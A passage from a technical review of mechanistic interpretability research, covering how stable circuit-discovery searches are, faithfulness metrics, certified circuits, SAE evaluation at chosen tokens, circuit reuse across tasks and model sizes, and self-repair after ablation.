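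Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new prompts did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism persists when the prompts change. But drawing new prompts also introduces sampling noise. The IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment, but on only 15% with new sets. This large gap suggests that the experiments differed in something besides the prompts, perhaps the size of the circuits.

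Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 250 pairs of prompts has a standard error of about 6% of the mean. The search can then reliably identify edges with large effects, but edges whose scores are within a few percent of the cutoff can still appear in one run and not the next.

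### The wording of the prompts

Paraphrasing changed the circuits least. Across the five combinations of task and model tested in all three experiments, the average overlap was 0.43 after resampling, 0.75 with new sets and 0.80 after paraphrasing. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that paraphrased prompts change circuits markedly. Overlap did fall to 0.64 for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B, but that is not the main pattern. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which are very simple.

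### The settings of the search

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied three settings: how the search estimates an edge's effect, how it combines the scores from different prompts, and what it replaces the original activation with. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit, the one most typical of the set.

On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the median circuit had 28 edges. When the search used the median score across prompts instead of the sum, and replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts instead of with averages, it found a circuit of ten edges. The two circuits shared only three edges but reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with errors of 19% and 20%.

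On IOI, the clean-corrupt average of gradients, which SAGE uses, found 19 edges in GPT-2 Small, 16 of which were in the 20-edge median circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama, it found nine edges, only one of which was in the six-edge median circuit.

Some overlap scores are very low because the circuits differ in size rather than in where they are located. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same method returned a circuit of 448 edges on IOI, while the median circuit had seven. Their overlap was 0.016, the highest score possible for circuits of those sizes, so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one.

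Méloux and colleagues ran 330 searches on greater-than in GPT-2 Small, varying many settings together. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Four edges in their list of the most frequent appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, although they report seven in their text. Three of the four involve MLP blocks, which SAGE's search does not cover. An edge from head 8.3 to the query of head 9.9 appeared in 79.7%.

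They also corrupted prompts with random noise of different strengths. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2, so a search that uses noise near that level needs extra care.

They advise running every search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and publishing the average overlap, along with how much the circuit's error varies. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8. In their own resampling experiments, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and report how the circuit changes when the corruption changes.

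Repeating the search takes little computation for a small model. At the speed that Hanna and colleagues reported for EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small, 100 runs would take about eight minutes. For SAGE, the useful result would be how often each edge appears in the final list. Méloux and colleagues' index treats all edges alike, so it can't distinguish a search that keeps dropping minor edges from one that keeps dropping the name movers' edges.

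### The test that judges the circuit

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores when the test changes. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, had reported a faithfulness of 87%.

- **Nodes or edges.** The original test left whole heads intact, including every connection between them. Keeping only the connections that the circuit lists gave substantially higher scores. With separate token positions, the median was well above 100%.
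- **Averages or other prompts.** Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- **Token positions.** Ignoring the positions at which the circuit's heads are supposed to act lowered the scores.
- **The prompts behind the average.** The more three-name prompts went into the average, the higher the score. Scores were also higher when the indirect object was the second name in the sentence.

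Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 137.5%. In the IOI data, averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

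Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. They show this with a tiny compiled transformer that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Setting that edge to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Three search methods had failed to fully recover this model's known circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search, all three recovered it perfectly.

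Since then, researchers have mostly standardised these choices without agreeing on which are right. MIB uses fixed corrupted prompts, so its scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from other tests. Méloux and colleagues tested how the choice of ablation affects the search itself. In GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG found the same 20 IOI edges with averages as with corrupted prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama, it found seven edges with overall averages and six with separate averages for each position, and only two edges appeared in both sets.

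### Which published circuits pass a statistical test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single faithfulness score with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The test allows a tolerance of ten percentage points around 50%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. If the two still rise and fall together, the circuit has missed something.
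- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled (Tracr) circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring completion | fail | fail | pass |
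| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits are correct by construction, so their results can be used to check the tests themselves. The induction and docstring circuits come from small transformers built for research. Both circuits from GPT-2 Small failed every test.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit has the property. A circuit fails only if there is enough evidence against that hypothesis, so a bad circuit would pass a test with too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests.

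Despite these failures, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary. But they are larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

When Shi and colleagues tested whether the circuits for IOI and greater-than were necessary, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing those of the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. One possible reason for the greater damage is that components that work against the right answer keep their clean input when only the circuit is corrupted. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit should not be judged only by the damage from removing it.

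### When several circuits are right

More data would reduce sampling noise but may not lead to a single answer. In the OR arrangement described earlier, a circuit that includes either one of the two redundant heads is fully faithful, and no number of prompts will distinguish the two circuits if faithfulness and size are the only criteria.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they tested how common it is in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that not both are, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These algorithms have different intermediate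 variables, so the neurons would represent different things under each.

The team listed every subnetwork and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For a given subnetwork, they also found several consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose activations might represent each algorithm's variables. They tested the matches by swapping activations, as in distributed alignment search. Both algorithms scored perfectly, each at several places in the network.

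This second result is more worrying for cross-sections because it concerns the location of a named variable. Even when one location gets a perfect score in a swapping experiment, another location or another variable may score just as well. However, the networks are tiny, and we can't infer from this experiment how many rival explanations would fit a trained language model. The instability in the Llama experiments is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since noise and estimation error can also make circuits differ.

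One reply is that explanations needn't be unique. If two accounts predict the model's behaviour and let researchers control it equally well, either will do. That may be enough for steering, but it is less satisfactory for deciding where to train or test an SAE.

Another reply is to add stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option, along with a framework in which an explanation must pass several complementary tests. In the OR example, requiring that the behaviour disappear when the circuit is removed would rule out both one-head circuits and leave the one with both heads. Shi and colleagues' independence test works this way. Such a criterion reduces the number of acceptable circuits but may still leave more than one.

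### Searches with guarantees

Anani and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee against changes in the sample of prompts. Their method works with any search that ignores the order of the prompts:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this many times and count how often each edge is selected.
3. If the share of runs that select an edge is above a threshold τ, certify the edge as in the circuit. If the share that reject it is above τ, certify it as out. Otherwise leave it undecided.

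The guarantee covers up to r edits to the set of prompts, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt, and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. All five affected prompts are deleted with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the edits then make no difference. The edits can therefore change an edge's share of the runs by at most 0.41, so an edge selected in more than 95% of runs would still be selected in more than 54%.

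According to the theorem, certified decisions stay the same, but this calculation alone shows only that an edge can't switch from in to out. A share of 54% is below the threshold, so the edge could become undecided. The result also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the shares come from a limited number of random runs.

Protecting against more edits means using fewer prompts in each run. With p = 0.9, each run uses only a tenth of the prompts on average, and even the strictest threshold protects against at most six edits. Paraphrasing every prompt in a set of 100 would count as 100 edits.

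The largest language model in the experiments was GPT-2 Small. On three tasks (IOI, a harder version of IOI, and greater-than), certified circuits built with EAP-IG as the underlying search had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Leaving out unstable edges therefore seems useful even without the guarantee. But a stable edge is not necessarily important. The errors in gradient estimates that Zhang and Wang measured could recur in every run, and the votes would then certify the wrong edges.

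According to Anani and colleagues, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use neural network verification to certify that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. Verification proves a property for every input in a range instead of testing a sample. It generally becomes much harder as networks grow, and a proof about one circuit does not show that a search would find the same circuit again.

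### The token at which an SAE is tested

Even at a stable site, an SAE's test score can depend on which token is used. A common test deletes one SAE feature from the residual stream and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. The feature may be active on hundreds of tokens, so the researcher has to choose one, usually the one where the feature is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the token then depends on the SAE under test. Two SAEs with nearly the same feature can peak at different tokens, so a difference between their scores may come from the choice of token.

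To isolate this effect, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting values, changing one training choice in each, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Because the starting values were the same, feature 50, for example, should mean roughly the same thing in all six. But any two of the SAEs picked the same token for only 13.9% of features, compared with 3.5% expected by chance. Agreement fell further with more evaluation text, because there were more tokens to choose from.

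Noël then measured how much of the variation in scores appeared to come from differences between SAEs on particular features. This share was 7.6% when each SAE used its own tokens and indistinguishable from zero when all six used the same tokens. For SAEs trained on Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another rule for choosing the common tokens. The choice among tokens where a feature was active accounted for 67.4% of the variation.

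These SAEs had little training, and the comparison covers only features that were active at a common token in all six (55% of those tested on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B). But the underlying disagreement also appears in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. Across 15 pairs, matched features peaked at the same token 30% to 48% of the time. Even almost identical features did so only 60.2% of the time.

Noël recommends reporting the token positions, measuring each feature at several of them, and using the same positions for every SAE in a comparison. Special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, should be left out. Dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activation also matters, because doing so reversed the ranking in one comparison between an SAE and a partly random one.

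The choice of token may also affect Cho and colleagues' comparison of BatchTopK and Gemma Scope features. Noël could not find the token positions in their paper, so part of the difference they reported could come from where they measured. SAGE avoids this problem because its search chooses the sites before any SAE is involved, so every SAE for a given model is evaluated at the same sites.

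## Do the searches work across tasks and model sizes?

A search can carry over to a new task or model in two ways. The procedure may work there without retuning, or the sites it found may still be the right ones. Most procedures run on new models after some adjustment, but the heads they find rarely match from one model to the next. The kinds of heads and the order in which they act are more often the same.

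### Heads that serve more than one task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the IOI circuit with the circuit for the Colored Objects task. Each prompt in that task lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, because GPT-2 Small does badly on the task. They traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage.

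Of the 32 heads that appeared in the IOI or Colored Objects circuit, 25 appeared in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word and end with mover heads that copy the answer. In between, the IOI circuit has three inhibition heads that steer the movers away from the repeated name, while the Colored Objects circuit has three "content gatherer" heads that bring the name of the object in question to the last token, which steers the movers towards the right colour. The IOI circuit also has a negative mover head.

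The three inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and patching them slightly improved the model's answers. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. The researchers had to know the answer to do this, so it is not a practical way to improve accuracy, but it shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works on both tasks, even though a search on Colored Objects alone would have left out the inhibition heads.

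The overlap was much lower for less similar tasks. Only three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also belong to the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital shares four of its 16 components with the IOI circuit, all of them mover heads. The denominators count only the new circuit's components, so a Jaccard index would be lower. The researchers chose Colored Objects because its solution seemed likely to resemble that of IOI, so its 78% overlap is probably near the top of the range.

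Tasks can share a site but use different features there. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined SAE features in the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, they identified 5 to 78 features for each of four tasks that involve copying, labelling, applying a rule or translating within the prompt. Most of these features belonged to a single task. A few recurred across tasks, and their number depended on the type of SAE.

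None of them was among the 12,900 features that Hoang and colleagues selected for the country a city belongs to. That set contains about a fifth of the SAE's features, so some overlap would be likely by chance, although the two selection methods differed. An SAE that passes a test on one task may therefore lack features for another task at the same site.

### Twelve tasks in six models

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, covered a wider range: 12 tasks, each with eight wordings, in six models. The tasks include forming plurals and past tenses, naming capitals and spelling words backwards. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The experiments use function vectors, which represent a task as a direction in the residual stream at the last token:

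function vector = average activation after 15 worked examples − average activation without examples.

Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, which should make the model perform the task. With the best layer and multiple, accuracy was 82% to 98% on past tenses and 85% to 100% on plurals, but only 3% to 39% on spelling words backwards. Accuracy on naming the category a word belongs to was 9% in base Llama and 90% in base Gemma. Steering worked best on tasks that the model already did fairly well without steering (r = 0.72 to 0.87).

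Vectors mostly worked on new wordings. In base Llama, the score for plurals was 85% with the original wording and 89% with others, while the score for translation into Spanish fell from 83% to 66%. These figures again use the best layer and multiple, so they show that the method carries over with retuning but don't establish that one setting works everywhere.

Nadaf then used activation patching to find the layers responsible for transfer between wordings, swapping the residual stream one layer at a time between a run steered with the right wording's vector and one steered with another wording's vector. Averaged over all layers, recovery was only 0.10 to 0.30, depending on the model. But past tense, plural, antonym and first-letter tasks reached perfect recovery at particular layers in four or five of the six models. Spelling backwards and reversing the sentiment of a phrase showed no recovery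 at any layer in five of the six models.

We would expect low averages if patching works at only a few layers. In a 32-layer model, perfect recovery at eight layers and none at the other 24 gives an average of 0.25. The zeros are not very informative, because the vectors hardly worked on those tasks and left little accuracy to recover. Both runs involve the same task, so the experiment finds where the difference between wordings matters, which may not be where the model represents the task.

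The best layers differed even between versions of one model. Recovery peaked at layers 12 to 18 in base Llama and at layers 24 to 32 in the instruction-tuned version. Nadaf writes that these peaks overlap with the best layers for steering, but in other results from the same paper, steering worked best at much earlier layers, mostly between 2 and 8.

The paper's main finding is that steering can work even when the logit lens fails to find the answer. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate residual stream to see which words it makes most likely. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens almost never ranked the right answer in its top ten at any layer. For capitals in base Llama, steering at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. In three combinations, the lens could find the answer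 but steering could not produce it. Probes with a hidden layer could find the answer in five of the ten cases where the lens failed.

Choosing sites with the logit lens would have missed layer 4, partly because the lens tests for the answer, while the vector probably carries something closer to the instruction to name a capital.

The readings may also reflect a measurement problem. At the last layer, the lens should nearly reproduce the model's own next-word scores. Yet when steering made base Llama name the right capital, the lens's accuracy stayed below 8% at every layer. The test may have scored the wrong token, such as "Paris" without its leading space, or the answer may often have come a few tokens later, since the steering score counted any answer within five tokens. In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's accuracy on the colours of objects from 1% to 92%. Nadaf attributes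 the contrast to different mechanisms in the two model families, but their tokenisers also differ.

### During training and in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran EAP-IG at many points over 300 billion tokens of training, using the tasks IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

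Individual heads changed roles during training while performance on the tasks stayed steady. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads turn "11" into "12", and head 5.9 was the main one until late in training, when head 11.0 became the main one.

The algorithm was more stable. For each step of the IOI circuit, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could feed the next step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios were generally above 50% (above 70% for the final step) and changed little once the circuit had formed. The researchers identified the relevant heads afresh at each checkpoint, so the kinds of head were stable, but not necessarily the individual heads. But unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M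 had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the tasks, but the lower values are weak evidence because there were at most six model sizes. If the pattern holds, a search that keeps a fixed number of edges will capture a smaller fraction of the circuit in a larger model.

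Negative name movers hinder the task in GPT-2 Small, where they lower the score of the right name, but help in the Pythia models, where they lower the score of the wrong one. Merullo and colleagues also found a helpful one in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, which attends to the repeated name and contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. SAGE separates edges by the sign of their effect, so it would put this kind of head in different groups in different models.

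As a preliminary test, Merullo and colleagues also patched the direct paths from heads to the logits in two larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also in the top ten for Colored Objects. In GPT-2 XL, the two top tens had no heads in common, although four of its IOI heads acted as movers on both tasks. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths for the same computation, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

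Their lists of heads allow a rough comparison of depth. The table includes the name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers with identified mover heads | Share of total depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 9–10 | 0.75–0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 15–19 | 0.63–0.79 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 21–27 | 0.58–0.75 |
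| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 35–39 | 0.73–0.81 |

Within this family, a researcher could reasonably start looking for movers about 60% to 80% of the way through the model. But this range is an unreliable guide elsewhere. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M acted as a name mover only a third of the way through the model's 12 layers, and the successor role shifted from layer 5 to layer 11.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

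The largest model in these studies is Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. They examined how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, but not how it knows which answer is right.

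When Chinchilla models had to choose a letter, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. A researcher therefore could not have found the circuit in a small Chinchilla and then looked for its counterpart in the large one.

Because the logits are a sum, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate every component's direct effect from the same forward pass. They averaged these effects over 128 prompts. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching these 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen subjects.

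These 45 components mostly form the last stage of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues call the result of such patching a cross-section, as Heimersheim and Nanda later did. To find earlier stages, Lieberum and colleagues had to work backwards. Head 24.18, which they called a content gatherer, had a much larger total effect than direct effect because it carries the content of the right option to the last token, where "correct letter" heads use that content to select a letter. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name for heads that do a similar job in GPT-2 Medium, a model about 200 times smaller.

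Lieberum and colleagues found the correct-letter heads but only partly explained what they represent. They reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on questions labelled A to D. When they replaced the labels with random capital letters, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although the model also did poorly on those prompts. A feature dictionary built for one set of labels might therefore fail on another, even if the search finds the right heads.

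### Newer models and harder cases

Chinchilla and Pythia are old models, and neither study tested a fully automated search. Later research has applied automated searches to larger, newer models. MIB includes models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the corrections to attribution patching described earlier ran on models with up to 32 billion.

A method that does well on standard tasks can still fail on a new one. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, first tried faster approximations to activation patching, including edge attribution patching, but they did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The study then used activation patching itself, and limited the computation by searching only attention heads and keeping every MLP block in the circuit.

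Mixture-of-experts models pose a different problem for gradient-based searches. Their layers contain several MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Patching an earlier component can change which experts the router selects, and a gradient does not predict this sudden switch. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) shows in theory how such models can store facts in sparse, task-specific circuits, and cites earlier evidence that experts in Qwen 1.5-MoE specialise in relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Experts would therefore be natural places to search.

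The searches are also harder to apply to models trained to reason at length. Those described so far score a model's prediction of the next token after a fixed prompt, but a reasoning model writes many tokens before it answers. If the clean and corrupted prompts lead to different chains of reasoning, their tokens no longer line up, and an activation in one run has no obvious counterpart in the other.

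### A null result in LLaMA-2 13B

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports that patching failed to locate the difference between right and wrong answers. The study uses 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. Each model processed every question twice, once with a correct one-token answer attached and once with a wrong one. Marín then replaced the residual stream in the wrong-answer run with its value from the correct-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the correct token's logit recovered.

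In LLaMA-2 13B, the mean effect was close to zero throughout the model. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on questions that required specialist knowledge, but the standard deviation was 0.96 and there was no clear peak at any layer. StableLM-2 1.6B showed roughly full recovery at every layer, with a mean of 1.38 on one type of question. Marín concluded that the code had matched StableLM's layers incorrectly and excluded that model.

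The result for LLaMA-2 is also doubtful. If two prompts differ only in their last token, every earlier position has the same activations in both runs, because attention never reads from later tokens. Replacing the residual stream at the last position therefore turns the wrong run into the correct one, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. This includes the first layer, where Marín argues that a valid patch could not recover the answer. LLaMA-2's scores near 0 therefore suggest an error, as do StableLM's scores above 1.

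Recovery could be low if the answers had more than one token. The example answers in the paper are whole sentences, although its protocol calls for single tokens. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the null result is weak evidence about whether the information is concentrated in one layer or spread over many. Marín also leaves that question open.

### What to set again for each model

Tokenisation can ruin an experiment without any obvious failure. Marín set aside Qwen2 1.5B because its tokeniser split some answers, so the measurements came from the middle of a word. The resulting flat profile looked like that of a model that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening bracket so that Chinchilla would put its probability on the bare letter instead of dividing it among variants with spaces or brackets. They had to change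 the format again for number labels. Merullo and colleagues could use only 47 countries in the capitals task because GPT-2 splits many other names into several tokens.

Prompt pairs also need checking whenever the tokeniser changes. If two names each take one token in GPT-2, one of them may take two tokens in another model, and the prompts would no longer line up token by token.

The right threshold depends on the model too. SAGE kept a fixed number of edges, with a higher limit for its largest model. Tigges and colleagues instead looked for the smallest circuit that achieved 80% of the model's performance using at most 5% of its edges. This makes circuits from different models easier to compare.

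*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. This is a reasonable way to find a compact circuit, but the type of ablation can then differ between models, which may partly explain differences in their circuit sizes.

Finally, the model has to be able to do the task. If it can't do the task at all, the recovery formula divides by almost zero, and random variation can produce a high score at a site that has nothing to do with the task. Pythia-70M never learns IOI, so Tigges and colleagues left it out of that analysis. For their four in-context tasks, Hoang and colleagues kept only prompts that Gemma answered correctly, which avoids the problem but means their results describe only the model's successes.

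## Does a high score mean that the feature is there?

Both high and low scores can mislead researchers about where a model represents a feature, even if the model does the task well and the search measures effects accurately. Researchers usually conclude that the model represents the feature at a site with a high score, and they tend to ignore sites with low scores.

### Information that the model doesn't use

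A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 Small, for example, each MLP block computes 3,072 hidden values per token, and a matrix then reduces these to the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore maps at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions to zero, so information in those dimensions cannot affect the output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines one such direction in the layer 8 block at the final "to" of IOI prompts. Activations along it differed according to which name came first, so a probe could have used it to read the order of the names. Patching this direction with its value from a prompt with the names reversed did not change the logit difference. The model does use the order at this token, but it gets that information from elsewhere. Conversely, function vectors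 have steered models at layers where the logit lens could not find the answer.

A flexible probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising the training words. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For IOI, a researcher could give every name a fixed random label, "red" or "blue", and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are random and played no part in the model's training, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them name by name.

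The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real attribute and 90% on the random labels, while a simpler probe scores 85% and 55%. The simpler probe is better evidence that the activations encode the attribute, because its selectivity is 30 points instead of five. Neither result shows that the model uses the attribute.

### Active features and influential features

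Researchers often choose SAE features by how closely their activations track a behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by steering or ablating those features. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this practice on eleven tasks with four combinations of model and SAE.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that a standard importance test ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first deletion changed the activations more. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but their overall results fit the same pattern. A gradient estimate correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97%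 of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a linear probe.

The probe does worse than a coin toss. One likely reason is that it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature active only on earlier tokens.

More prompts of the same kind would not necessarily help. Suppose two features, x and y, always have equal activations in the available prompts, and the output has the same value too. The model could be computing x, y or 3x − 2y, and all three fit the data perfectly. But if both features are 3, setting y to 0 would change the output by 0, −3 or +6, respectively. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without strong assumptions about the model, no statistic based only on activations and outputs determines the effect of an intervention that moves activations in a direction the prompts do not cover.

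The study supports searching with interventions, or with gradients that estimate their effects. It doesn't show that a feature with a large effect represents the concept its activations suggest, because it measured success by the size and direction of the effect.

### Important sites with low scores

An ablation can also have little effect because other components compensate for it. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers that do this in the IOI circuit. In the JuntaLearner experiments described earlier, this compensation hid 88% of the effect of corrupting the name movers.

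In an invented example, a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a backup head adds 0.2. Ablating the name mover raises the backup head's contribution to 1.6.

| Heads ablated | Contribution left | Drop from 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Backup | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 2.2 |

The name mover's score is only 30% of what it contributes. Ablating both heads together has a total effect of 2.2, while their separate scores add up to 0.8.

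In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On prompts about facts, they measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred word. They then replaced that output with its value on other prompts and measured the total drop in the score. For most prompts and layers, the total drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since replacing the output removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

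In the examples studied closely, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. On average, the compensation was only partial. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could have trained it to compensate for damage.

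Some of this self-repair requires no backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to the normalisation before the logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the components together write 6 units towards the right answer, one head writes 2 of them, and the stream's size is 10. The normalised value is 6/10 = 0.6. Removing the head would lower this to 4/10 = 0.4 if the size stayed the same. If the size also falls to 9, the value is 4/9 ≈ 0.44, so the smaller divisor recovers about a fifth of the loss.

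The same paper describes self-repair as noisy and hard to summarise in one number, so researchers can't multiply every ablation score by a fixed correction. They can instead ablate likely backups together, or hold later heads at their clean values.

A site can also score low because the signal is spread over several heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, measured this while disputing a criticism of subspace patching. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the order of the names at the final token, then counted how often swapping it changed GPT-2 Small's answer as predicted:

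| Activation searched, layer 8 | Swaps that changed the answer as predicted |
|---|---|
| Any single head | 0% |
| Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together | under 20% |
| Output of all the heads | about 48% |
| Residual stream after the layer | about 70% |

Heads 8.6 and 8.10 are both S-inhibition heads. The residual stream does better partly because it also contains the output of the S-inhibition heads in layer 7. This measure counts only changed answers, so a search that uses the logit difference could still find these heads one at a time.

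### Where a feature forms and where it passes through

Activation patching doesn't distinguish a head that computes a feature from one that relays a feature computed by an earlier component. This matters little for choosing where to test an SAE, because the feature is present in both kinds of head, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know which weights produce the feature.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compare a base model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. They give both models the same input and copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model. If the component's new weights produce the signal, the base model's internal state should move towards the trained model's.

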